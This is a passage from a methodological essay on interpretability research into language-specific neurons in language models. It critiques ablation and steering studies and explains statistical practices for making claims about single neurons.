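Setting a neuron to zero doesn't always turn it off, however. Some studies change only the gate, the output of the function act. In Llama and Qwen models, this function turns negative inputs into small negative outputs, as low as −0.28, and Gemma's function behaves similarly. If an English neuron's gate is usually slightly negative on Indonesian text, setting the gate to zero raises its value.

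Results in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* fit this explanation. The researchers gave models factual sentences in Indonesian with the answer missing and checked whether changing the English neurons made the English answer more likely relative to the Indonesian one. In Gemma 2 2B, setting these neurons to zero had this effect for every sentence, while setting them to the 10th percentile of their activation values had it for only 10 percent of sentences.

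Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, also argue that zero isn't a true "off" value, because setting neurons to the 10th percentile did more damage than setting them to zero in their question-answering tests. Their results are mixed, though. With neurons selected by LAPE in Llama 3.1 8B, the 10th percentile was worse for Vietnamese, but zero was worse for Hindi.

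Another option is to replace the activation with an average from another language, for example by fixing Hindi neurons at their average on English text. The neurons then lose their usual level on Hindi, take on one typical of English, and have the same activation at every token. Any of these changes could cause the effect on the output.

Fixing a Hindi neuron at its average activation on Hindi text is more informative about its cue, because this keeps the neuron's overall level and removes only the variation between tokens. If the neuron only signals that the text is Hindi, the model's output should change little. If the model gets worse, the variation matters, and the cue is probably narrower than Hindi text as a whole.

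Mondal and colleagues ran such a test for a different purpose. They fixed the Chinese neurons of Llama 3.1 8B at their average activation on Chinese Wikipedia while the model answered questions in Chinese. The F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 77.5 to 62.8. In the same test for Hindi, the score rose slightly, from 64.1 to 65.5. The Chinese neurons may therefore carry information that changes from token to token, while the Hindi neurons carry a steadier signal. But the drop in the Chinese score could also have occurred because the neurons' average activation on Wikipedia differs from their average on the questions.

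The last option is to add activation. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov and colleagues change the activations of each neuron $i$ on the target language's list to

$$\mathbf{a}_{:,i} \leftarrow \mathbf{a}_{:,i} + b_i$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{:,i}$ contains the neuron's activations at all positions in the text and $b_i$ is its average activation on the target language. This raises the neuron's level and keeps the variation between tokens. The neuron receives the extra activation whatever the text contains, so the result shows what the neuron promotes and is silent about its cue.

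| Change to a Hindi neuron | What an effect suggests | What it adds about the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Zero at every token | the model uses the neuron on this text | almost nothing |
| Its average on English | the neuron's level helps select the language | almost nothing |
| Its average on Hindi | variation between Hindi tokens matters | the cue is probably narrower than "Hindi text" |
| Added activation | the neuron promotes Hindi output | nothing |

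Disabling any few hundred neurons may harm a model, so these tests need a control that disables the same number of random neurons. Verma and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from the whole model, which is a fairly weak control because many neurons chosen this way are nearly inactive on the text. Control neurons matched to the language-specific ones by layer and firing rate, as for close reading, would be better.

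Many random sets are also needed to show how much the results vary by chance. Verma and colleagues compared the target set with one random set across 100 sentences, using a paired t-test. A low p-value shows that the target set differs from that random set, but another random set might have given a different result.

### Zeroing and replacing neurons in Hindi and English

Verma and colleagues ablated the sets of neurons from their shuffling and romanization experiments and tested the model on the first 100 FLORES+ sentences in each language. They changed the neurons in all layers at once and calculated the perplexity ratio, which is the perplexity after the change divided by the perplexity before it. A ratio above 1 means the model predicts the text worse after the change.

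They zeroed the neurons they had selected from both ordered and shuffled text, and separately those they had selected only from ordered text. These are the perplexity ratios for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B:

| Language | Selected from both, 1B | Selected from ordered text only, 1B | Selected from both, 8B | Selected from ordered text only, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.12 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
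| French | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Hindi | 2.79 | 1.08 | 4.35 | 0.86 |
| Chinese | 1.22 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.93 |

The random sets gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.06 in the 1B model and between 0.96 and 1.02 in the 8B model. The increases for Hindi are far outside these ranges.

After Verma and colleagues zeroed the Hindi neurons selected from both kinds of text, the 1B model sometimes changed script in the middle of a word when generating text. It wrote "Lockwood" with a Devanagari *l* followed by Latin letters, and कriminal with a Devanagari *k*. The letters fit together by sound, so the model seems to have preserved the word but not the script. Gemma 2 2B made similar mistakes in Chinese, such as 斯坦ford, where the two characters stand for "Stan". The researchers saw no mixing within words after zeroing random neurons or those selected only from ordered text.

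In other examples the model stopped producing Hindi altogether. Given a Hindi sentence about a footballer's 49 matches for his club, it continued in English with "the 49-year-old Spaniard", turning the number of matches into an age.

These examples suggest that some of the neurons promote Devanagari tokens. Either the Devanagari letters or the Hindi function words in the prompts could be activating those neurons, and the examples don't show which.

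For the romanization sets, Verma and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average on the other language:

| Text and replacement | Neurons | 1B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi text, English averages | selected only from native script | 0.31 | 7.74 |
| Hindi text, English averages | selected from both scripts | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| English text, Hindi averages | selected only from native script | 1.50 | 0.82 |
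| English text, Hindi averages | selected from both scripts | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the 1B model, replacing the Hindi neurons selected using only native-script text lowered perplexity by more than two thirds. Many of the model's continuations turned into fluent English, so the drop didn't reflect better Hindi. Verma and colleagues attribute it to this switch, since the model assigns English a higher probability. In the 8B model, the same replacement multiplied perplexity by almost eight, which they attribute to switches into other languages such as Bengali.

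The explanation for the 1B model makes sense only if perplexity was measured on the model's own continuations. A model that has shifted towards English should predict a fixed Hindi sentence worse, as the 8B model did. The English continuations are reasonable evidence that these neurons affect which language the model produces, but the ratio of 0.31 is hard to interpret.

### How badly the models predicted the text before ablation

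Verma and colleagues report both the ratio $R$ and the difference $D$ between the perplexities before and after ablation. Together these allow an estimate of the original perplexity $P$. The perplexity after ablation is $RP$, so $D = RP - P$ and

$$P = \frac{D}{R - 1}.$$

For English in the 1B model, zeroing the neurons selected from both ordered and shuffled text gives a ratio of 1.116 and a difference of 272.3, so $P \approx 272.3/0.116 \approx 2{,}350$. The other three interventions on English neurons give estimates of $P$ between 2,350 and 2,400. In the 8B model, the estimates of $P$ for English range from about 240 to 310.

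The Hindi estimates vary more, from 1,070 to 2,750 in the 1B model and from 90 to 200 in the 8B model. The reported ratio is an average over sentences, so the estimate gives more weight to sentences on which the ablation had a large effect. The calculation can also fail. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing the Hindi neurons selected from both ordered and shuffled text gave an average ratio of 1.11 but an average difference of −34. Perplexity must have risen on some sentences and fallen on others where it was already high.

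A perplexity of 2,350 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2,350 equally likely tokens at every step. Models of this size normally have a perplexity in the tens on ordinary English prose. Even the 8B model's 300 is far too high, so the measurement may be faulty. For example, the researchers might have omitted the token that marks the beginning of a text, or counted the filler tokens that make all sentences in a batch equally long.

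The p-values also suggest a problem common to all the sentences. When Verma and colleagues replaced the English neurons selected only from native script in the 1B model, the average ratio was 1.50, compared with 0.96 for random neurons (p = 5 × 10⁻⁸⁹). With 100 sentences, a p-value this low implies that the gap between the two ratios had a standard deviation of only about 0.07. The gap would normally vary more across sentences on different subjects, but a fault at the beginning of every sentence could make it this uniform.

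High original perplexities make the ratios hard to interpret because a model can improve its score just by becoming less confident in wrong predictions. Switching off random neurons lowered the 1B model's English perplexity by about 109 in one comparison and raised it by about 100 in another. In Gemma 2 2B, the ratios for random sets ranged from 0.15 to 3.15. The random control has an identical result in both of Gemma's English comparisons, although the two target sets probably differ in size.

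Small differences from a ratio of 1 are therefore weak evidence in either direction, however low the p-value. The large increases for Hindi in both Llama models are more credible, partly because the generated text also mixes scripts, and that evidence doesn't depend on the perplexity calculation. Repeating the ablations in a setup where the original perplexities are normal would show which of the smaller effects are real.

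### Whether the model needs the stable neurons most

Verma and colleagues conclude that the neurons that stay selected when the script or word order changes are the ones necessary for generation. Their shuffling results support this for Hindi and, to a lesser extent, for Chinese, but not for English and French in the 8B model. If the stable neurons were necessary, zeroing them should raise perplexity in both languages. Zeroing the English ones instead lowers perplexity to 0.925 of its original value. The French ratio is 0.959, indistinguishable from the 0.955 for random neurons (p = 0.81).

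The romanization results mostly contradict the main text's claim that neurons independent of script are causally important. In both Llama models, replacing the Hindi neurons selected from both scripts changes perplexity by only 5 or 6 percent, while replacing those selected only from native script has a far larger effect. According to the paper's appendix, neurons independent of script are therefore not causally important. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the replacement raises perplexity to 2.23 times its original value for the Hindi neurons selected from both scripts, and lowers it to 0.68 times that value for those selected only from native script.

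Set size may explain much of the pattern in the 1B model. A language with a distinctive script typically keeps about four fifths of its selected neurons after shuffling but only about one fifth after romanization. So in each experiment, the set with the larger effect on Hindi was probably also much larger than the other set.

Random controls of matching size don't solve this problem, because they only show whether each set matters more than the same number of random neurons. Researchers could compare two sets directly by zeroing the same number of neurons from each, such as 100, and repeating this with many different draws.

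The English neurons in the romanization experiment are also a poor test of the role of script because, like the Spanish ones, they can drop off the list only when the other languages change. The ratio of 1.50 in the 1B model shows that replacing these neurons' activations with their Hindi averages affects English, but it doesn't show that the neurons depend on the script English is written in.

### Steering the model into another language

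The goal of steering is to make a model produce a chosen language. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions in 21 languages. They set the activations of the neurons for the question's language to zero or slightly below, and added to the activations of the neurons for a target language. A program then identified the language of each answer.

The best method produced the target language 55.4 percent of the time when it used the 5 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, and 42.3 percent of the time when it used only 1 percent. Adding activation without switching off the neurons for the question's language succeeded 43.3 percent of the time, and fixing activations at the target average instead of adding to them succeeded about 43 percent of the time. The interventions succeeded more often for languages such as German, Chinese and Japanese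 than for those with less training data.

Some of the answers help to separate understanding a language from producing it. With its Russian neurons switched off, the model answered the Russian question "Where are you from?" in German: *Ich komme aus Deutschland*, "I come from Germany". It had understood the question, so these neurons were probably more important for producing Russian than for reading it. One very common question is weak evidence, though, and longer Russian texts would be a better test.

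The answer also names Germany. When the researchers asked the model its name in French and forced it to answer in Korean, it gave a Korean name. The added activation may promote topics associated with the language, or Germany may be the most likely country for the model to name once it has begun to write in German. Questions such as "What is two plus three?" would avoid this ambiguity because the answer doesn't depend on the country.

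Gurgurov and colleagues also switched off the neurons for several languages, one after another, while the model answered 70 English questions. After they switched off the English neurons, a few answers came in Spanish, French or Russian. Once they had switched off the French neurons too, the replacement language was usually Russian. Russian uses a different alphabet from English and isn't closely related to it, so neither a shared alphabet nor a close family relationship seems to determine which language replaces English. Some answers stayed in English throughout.

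*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* reports much higher success, above 90 percent on average, but measures success differently. The researchers used incomplete factual sentences such as "Dublin is the capital city of" and counted an intervention as successful if it made the answer in the target language more likely relative to the answer in the sentence's own language. For example, an intervention would count as successful if it raised the probability of the Chinese answer from one in a billion to one in a million and left the English probability unchanged, even though the model would still answer in English.

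The best results came from fixing each neuron's activation at its highest or median sentence average in the target language. The method worked poorly for very similar languages. Steering Indonesian sentences towards Malay succeeded only 57 percent of the time in Gemma 2 2B and 48 percent in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The two languages share many words, so neurons that promote Malay words will often promote Indonesian ones as well.

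Translation tests in the same study suggest that the neurons mostly affect which language the model writes in. The tests used BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When the prompt didn't name the target language, steering SeaLLMs 7B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, towards Indonesian raised its score from 0.5 to 26.9. When the prompt did name Indonesian, steering raised the score only from 30.0 to 30.6. Steering therefore had much the same effect as naming Indonesian in the prompt, but hardly improved the translation itself.

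Mondal and colleagues tested whether these neurons help a model apply skills learned in English to other languages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on English examples of a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They tested it in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu, with the neurons for the test language fixed at their average value. Accuracy fell from 80.5 to 79.5 percent in Vietnamese, but rose from 75.0 to 75.2 percent in Hindi and from 70.0 to 70.4 percent in Urdu. Training only the language-specific neurons in the feed-forward layers didn't help either, and training random neurons gave similar results.

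Gurgurov and colleagues did find modest improvements on several tasks, especially translation and question answering. They added to the neurons' activations instead of replacing them, which may have preserved information the model needed. The two studies also used different languages and training procedures, so the method may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Attention heads that choose the script

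Neurons are not the only part of the model that affects the script of its output. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov and colleagues examined attention heads, the parts of a layer that each bring in information from earlier positions. They took 50 sentences in both native script and Latin letters and ran Llama 3.1 8B on each version. Then they copied the output of one head at the last token from one run into the other, and measured the change in

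$$m = \log \sum_{t \in V_{\mathrm{nat}}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in V_{\mathrm{lat}}} e^{z_t}$$

where $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$ as the next token, and $V_{\mathrm{nat}}$ and $V_{\mathrm{lat}}$ are the tokens that begin with native-script and Latin letters. A higher $m$ means that the model is more likely to continue in the native script.

For Hindi, five of the model's 1,024 heads stood out, in layers 20, 24, 26 and 30. The researchers tested them on 70 other prompts. Copying the five heads' outputs from the Devanagari run at every step switched the model from Latin letters to Devanagari on all 70 prompts. Copying them only at the first generated token switched the script on 36 percent, so the heads seem to influence the script throughout the answer. Copying the outputs of only the top three heads, or of five random heads, had no effect.

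In the other direction, from Devanagari to Latin letters, no single head had a large effect. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that non-Latin output depends on a small set of heads, while Latin output comes from many weak contributions across the model. The contrast was less sharp when they changed the heads together. Copying the heads' outputs from the Latin run at every step switched 77 percent of answers to Latin letters, but copying them only at the first token switched 4 percent.

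The heads can switch the script, but the model can usually write Devanagari without them. When the researchers set the top ten heads to zero, only 20 percent of Devanagari answers changed to Latin letters. Ablating neurons could be misleading in the same way, because a neuron may have a strong effect when active even if other parts of the model can compensate for its loss.

The researchers also steered the script by adding a vector, calculated from the average difference between native-script and romanized text in Hindi and Arabic, to the residual stream in every layer. Adding it in the non-Latin direction occasionally moved Polish output towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai script and French towards Arabic script. Because the same vector led to different scripts, it seems to represent a contrast between Latin and non-Latin writing. Something else, perhaps including language-specific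 neurons, must determine which non-Latin script the model uses.

Gurgurov and colleagues leave open the possibility that neurons also supply the signal that the heads use. This is plausible because many of the model's language-specific neurons come before the last of these heads. Researchers could test this by zeroing the Hindi neurons that come before each of the five heads and checking whether the head's output changes more than when they zero matched random neurons.

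Researchers could also use the heads to test which cue activates a late Hindi neuron, because copying the heads' outputs changes the neuron's input instead of its activation. They could run the model on romanized Hindi, copy in the five heads' outputs from the Devanagari run, and record the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, when the model has read only Latin letters. If a neuron in layer 31 is normally inactive there but fires after the change, Devanagari letters in the text can't be its only cue, and it probably responds to the script the model is about to write.

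## Combining the tests into a claim about one neuron

Each test that changes the text rules out only some explanations of why a neuron fires, so a researcher has to compare the results of several tests before making a claim about one neuron.

The table shows the share of words on which each of three invented Hindi neurons fires. In this example, a researcher has recorded the neurons on 300 Hindi news sentences of 20 words each, on altered versions of those sentences, and on Marathi and English translations. All three fire on about 2 percent of words in ordinary English and Russian.

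| Neuron (invented) | Hindi in Devanagari | Hindi romanized | Marathi | English in Devanagari | Shuffled Hindi | Hindi without function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

### Neuron A: the script

Neuron A hardly ever fires on romanized Hindi, so Hindi grammar and Indian topics aren't enough to activate it. It could still respond to Hindi words in their usual spelling, but the 55 percent on English in Devanagari rules that out as the main cue, so "Devanagari" is a good description so far.

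The table doesn't show whether A responds to the script as a whole or to something that nearly all Devanagari text contains, such as a common vowel sign or a token made of the first bytes of many letters. The researcher could test for the vowel sign by using sentences without the most common ones, and for the token by splitting the same words into different tokens. A might also fire on Gujarati or Bengali, whose scripts are related to Devanagari. If A is in a late layer, the researcher should also check the last English word before a switch to Devanagari, because firing there would suggest that A responds to the script that comes next.

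### Neuron B: function words

Neuron B keeps most of its activity when Hindi is written in Latin letters and nearly all of it when the words are shuffled, so neither script nor word order can be its main cue. Marathi shares much of its grammar with Hindi but has mostly different function words, and B fires on only 6 percent of Marathi words. Removing the function words from Hindi text lowers B's firing rate there to 8 percent.

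Suppose 35 percent of the words in the original sentences are function words, and B fires on 8 percent of the other words there too. It must then fire on nearly all the function words:

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.65 \times 0.08}{0.35} \approx 0.99$$

B might instead fire on half the function words and stay active on the word after each. Or it might fire on the word before a function word, because the model predicts that one will follow. Deleting the function words would silence B in all three cases, but the positions where it fires can distinguish them. In *Rām ne*, for example, firing at *Rām* would point to a prediction.

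Deleting the same number of content words would show whether B stops firing on any broken text, and inserting Hindi function words into English sentences would show whether those words are enough to activate it. In everyday romanized Hindi, some function words are spelled like English ones. For example, थे ("were") becomes *the*, and तो ("then") becomes *to*. If B fires on *the* in romanized Hindi but not in English, it depends on the surrounding language as well as the word.

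### Neuron C: no single cue

Neuron C loses much of its activity under every change except shuffling the words, so word order probably has little effect on it. No single cue explains all the results.

Some of C's activations may need both Devanagari letters and Hindi vocabulary. C fires on 0.45 of the words in ordinary Hindi. If either cue were enough by itself, and the rates in the table measured each one correctly, C could fire on at most 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38 of the words, even if the two cues never coincided. A neuron's gate depends on a sum, so two inputs that are each too weak to bring it above zero can do so together.

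The gap could also arise because the model has not seen these romanized Hindi spellings before. The next step is to repeat the romanized test with everyday spellings and to add romanized Hindi without function words, so that script and function words vary independently. The researcher should also look at how the activations are distributed, because a rate of 20 percent could mean that C fires on every word in one sentence out of five, which would make topic a likely cue.

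### Sentences as the observations

The rates for neuron A come from 6,000 words, but these are not independent observations, because attention carries information from one word to the next and all the words in a sentence share its topic and style. Treating such observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in a further 36 percent.

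Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for benchmarks whose questions come in related groups, and it works equally well for words in sentences. If every sentence has $m$ words, and firing on any two words of a sentence has correlation $\rho$, the formula for the standard error reduces to

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $p$ is the firing rate and $n$ the total number of words. For neuron A on ordinary Hindi, the first factor is 0.0063, which would give a 95 percent interval of 61 to 63 percent. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the second factor is 2.6 and the interval widens to 59 to 65 percent. The 6,000 words then provide about as much information as 900 independent ones.

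In three real benchmarks, Miller found that the corrected standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large as the uncorrected ones. The 1.9 figure comes from a benchmark with the same questions in many languages. An analysis that pools translations of a sentence should therefore treat them as one group.

Sentences can also be related to one another. FLORES+ developed from a collection of 3,001 sentences taken from only 1,175 articles (*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, 2021). Verma and colleagues tested their ablations on the first 100 FLORES+ sentences, which may come from only about 40 articles. Among the examples they print, two neighbouring sentences are about the same footballer and another two are about the same demonstration. Grouping the sentences by article would probably raise their very low p-values.

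The best way to compare two versions of a text is to calculate the difference within each sentence and average the differences. Sentences that activate a neuron often in one version tend to do so in the other, and pairing removes this shared variation. The share of words that activate neuron A is 7 percentage points lower in English written in Devanagari than in Hindi. If the two shares correlate at 0.5 across sentences, the 95 percent interval for the difference is about 4 to 10 points, so A does respond slightly more to Hindi.

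Shuffling changes how often A fires by 1 point. With a correlation of 0.9, the interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 points, which is good evidence that word order has little effect on A's firing rate. A p-value above 0.05 would be much weaker evidence on its own, because a small sample could produce one even if the effect were large.

### Testing many neurons

Running five comparisons on each of the 781 Hindi neurons in Llama 3.1 8B makes 3,905 tests. Even if none of the changes affected any neuron, about 195 tests would give a p-value below 0.05.

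The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.000013. It suits a claim about one neuron chosen from the whole list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and suits a claim about many neurons. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest of the $m$ p-values is at most $kq/m$, and accepts the results with the $k$ smallest p-values. With $q = 0.1$, on average no more than 10 percent of the accepted results are false, provided the tests are independent or positively related.

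*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends reporting corrected results beside uncorrected ones to show how much the selection matters. It also uses intervals that remain valid when a researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they are clear. With ordinary intervals, adding sentences until the interval excludes zero makes a false result more likely.

The same problem affects SAE features. Enkhbayar (2025) examined 512 very active features of Pythia 70M in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* to find which ones were related to whether a film review was positive or negative. The method gives each feature an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the reviews' labels. It keeps only the features that help a classifier sufficiently more than their copies do. It kept 129 features at a false discovery rate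 of 10 percent.

Enkhbayar interprets this to mean that at most 10 percent of the 129 are false positives and that the other three quarters of the features are noise. Neither conclusion follows. The 10 percent is an average over repeated experiments, so the share could be higher in this one. A feature that fails the test may have a real effect that is too small to detect with the available data.

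### Comparing with an untrained network

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove every false result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple tests, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports similar results from a language model with random weights, in which some internal values correlated with whether film reviews were positive.

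A correction would remove those correlations. Other patterns are clearly stronger than chance but just as strong in a network with random weights, so the paper recommends running the same analysis on such networks.

This control is especially important for LAPE, which always selects a fixed share of the neurons and so would select some even in an untrained model. Suppose each neuron in such a model fires on a random half of all tokens. The chance that a given neuron fires on all ten of the most common Hindi function words is 1 in 1,024. In a network the size of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, about 450 would do so. Someone who read only Hindi passages could describe these as function-word neurons, although they would also fire on about half of all English words.

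Twenty random networks are enough for a simple test. The researcher scores every neuron in each network, for example by how much its rate falls when the function words are removed, and records the highest score. If B's score is higher than all 20 of these, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Using the highest scores also accounts for the researcher having chosen B from a long list.

Besides models with random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests comparing against networks with only some layers randomized and against partly trained models, which could show whether B's response develops early or late in training.

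### Fresh text and a second reader

Noise usually inflates the measured effect of the neuron that ranks first in a search. If all 781 Hindi neurons had the same true drop under romanization, and each measurement had a standard error of 1.6 points, the largest measured drop would exceed the true one by about 5 points. Testing the chosen neuron on new sentences removes this bias. The new sentences should come from different articles, and preferably from a different kind of source.

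Before running the test, the researcher should write down which results would count against the description. For B, the researcher might predict that it fires on at least 80 percent of function words and at most 15 percent of other words. If the researcher changes the description after seeing the results, the new version should be tested on another set of sentences.

New text should also include contexts that the original corpus lacked. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues describes a neuron that seemed to respond to horse racing until researchers generated new contexts and found that it responded to racing in general. Similarly, a neuron described as responding to Hindi postpositions could also respond to those of Urdu or Punjabi.

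A second reader should examine the passages without knowing the hypothesis or which test each passage came from. This reader writes a description before receiving a list of categories and sorting the activations into them. The two readers' rate of agreement can be misleading when one category dominates. Suppose both assign 80 percent of 200 activations to "function word" and agree on 85 percent of the 200. They would agree on 68 percent by chance, so Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieve, is only (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.53. Their disagreements often show where the categories are unclear, for example whether a Hindi auxiliary verb counts as a function word.

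### Reporting several cues

A neuron like C needs a description that gives each cue separately. Suppose the researcher has found that C also responds to names, and records it on 1,000 new words of Hindi in Devanagari:

| Type of word | Words | C fires on | Share of C's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 350 | 255 (73%) | 57% |
| Names of people and places | 120 | 90 (75%) | 20% |
| All others | 530 | 105 (20%) | 23% |

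The names may also explain part of the earlier results, because the English translation contains the same names. If they are equally common there and C responds to them equally often, they account for about 9 of the 18 percentage points on English written in Devanagari. Replacing the names with ordinary nouns would show whether the letters still have an effect.

One can compare descriptions by calculating the Jaccard similarity between the words each description matches and the words that activate the neuron. One method in the survey by Sajjad and colleagues uses this similarity to build descriptions from simpler concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not". The description "function words" scores 255/545, or 0.47, barely better than the label C started with, "every Hindi word", which scores 450/1,000, or 0.45. "Function words or names" improves the score to 345/575, or 0.60, but still leaves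 nearly a quarter of the activations unexplained.

An extra category can raise the score by chance on the text used to choose it, so it should be kept only if it also raises the score on new text. Combining cues with "or" is also a different claim from combining them with "and". If C fires on either function words or names, each should activate it without the other, whereas a neuron that needs both a function word and Devanagari script should be silent when only one is present.

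Sometimes two descriptions fit equally well. "Devanagari letters" and "tokens made from the first bytes of Devanagari letters" might both predict neuron A's activations perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that the data can't distinguish, rather than choosing one. Choosing the simplest one isn't always possible, because the remaining explanations can be equally simple.

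### When to describe a group or an SAE feature

A group of neurons may represent a cue that no single neuron in it represents well. Sajjad and colleagues cite an analysis of translation models in which small, fixed categories such as articles and months of the year involved few neurons, while nouns involved many. A single neuron for Hindi function words is therefore more plausible than one for Hindi nouns. The number of neurons involved also depends on the model. In another study they cite, two elements of a simple word vector were enough to identify a grammatical category, but matching that performance took up to 35 elements of a vector from BERT, whose vectors depend on context.

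It makes sense to describe a group of neurons, rather than a single one, when a weighted sum of several predicts the cue much better than any one of them. The same is true when switching off one neuron has little effect but switching off several has a large one, because the others can compensate for a single loss. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 20 neurons have more than a million, but a classifier can suggest a group. An L1 penalty favours a few neurons, while an L2 penalty tends to spread the weight over neurons that fire together. If two neurons are nearly interchangeable, the L1 penalty may keep only one, so a neuron it leaves out may still be relevant.

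The researcher can then compute the group's weighted sum on the same six texts, using weights fixed in advance. The report should also give each member's rate, since the rates may differ.

An SAE feature is the better unit when it has one clear cue and the neuron has several. If one feature responds to Hindi function words and another to names, describing them may be more useful than describing C. But a feature depends on how the researchers trained the SAE, and a second training run may not produce the same one. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should treat consistency between runs as an essential test of an SAE. One type of SAE reached a consistency of about 0.97, but in an artificial setting where it had the right number of features available. To check a language-specific feature, researchers can find its closest match in a second SAE and see whether the two give similar rates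 on the six texts.

Clear descriptions alone aren't enough evidence for a feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work that found apparently meaningful SAE features in language models with random weights.

### A checklist for published claims

These questions help to judge a claim that a neuron "encodes" a language:

- Does "encodes" mean that the neuron fires on the language, that it promotes the language in the output, or only that a classifier can identify the language from it? Low entropy is evidence for the first meaning alone.
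- Do any of the comparison languages share the script or belong to the same family?
- Did the researchers follow the same neuron through every version of the text, or did they select neurons again each time?
- Have they tried the proposed cue without the language, and the language without the cue?
- How many separate sentences or articles does the result rest on, and do the intervals take this into account?
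- How many neurons did they examine before choosing this one, and did they confirm the result on new text?
- Do control neurons or untrained networks give a similar result?
- What share of the neuron's activations does the description predict, and which other descriptions would do as well?
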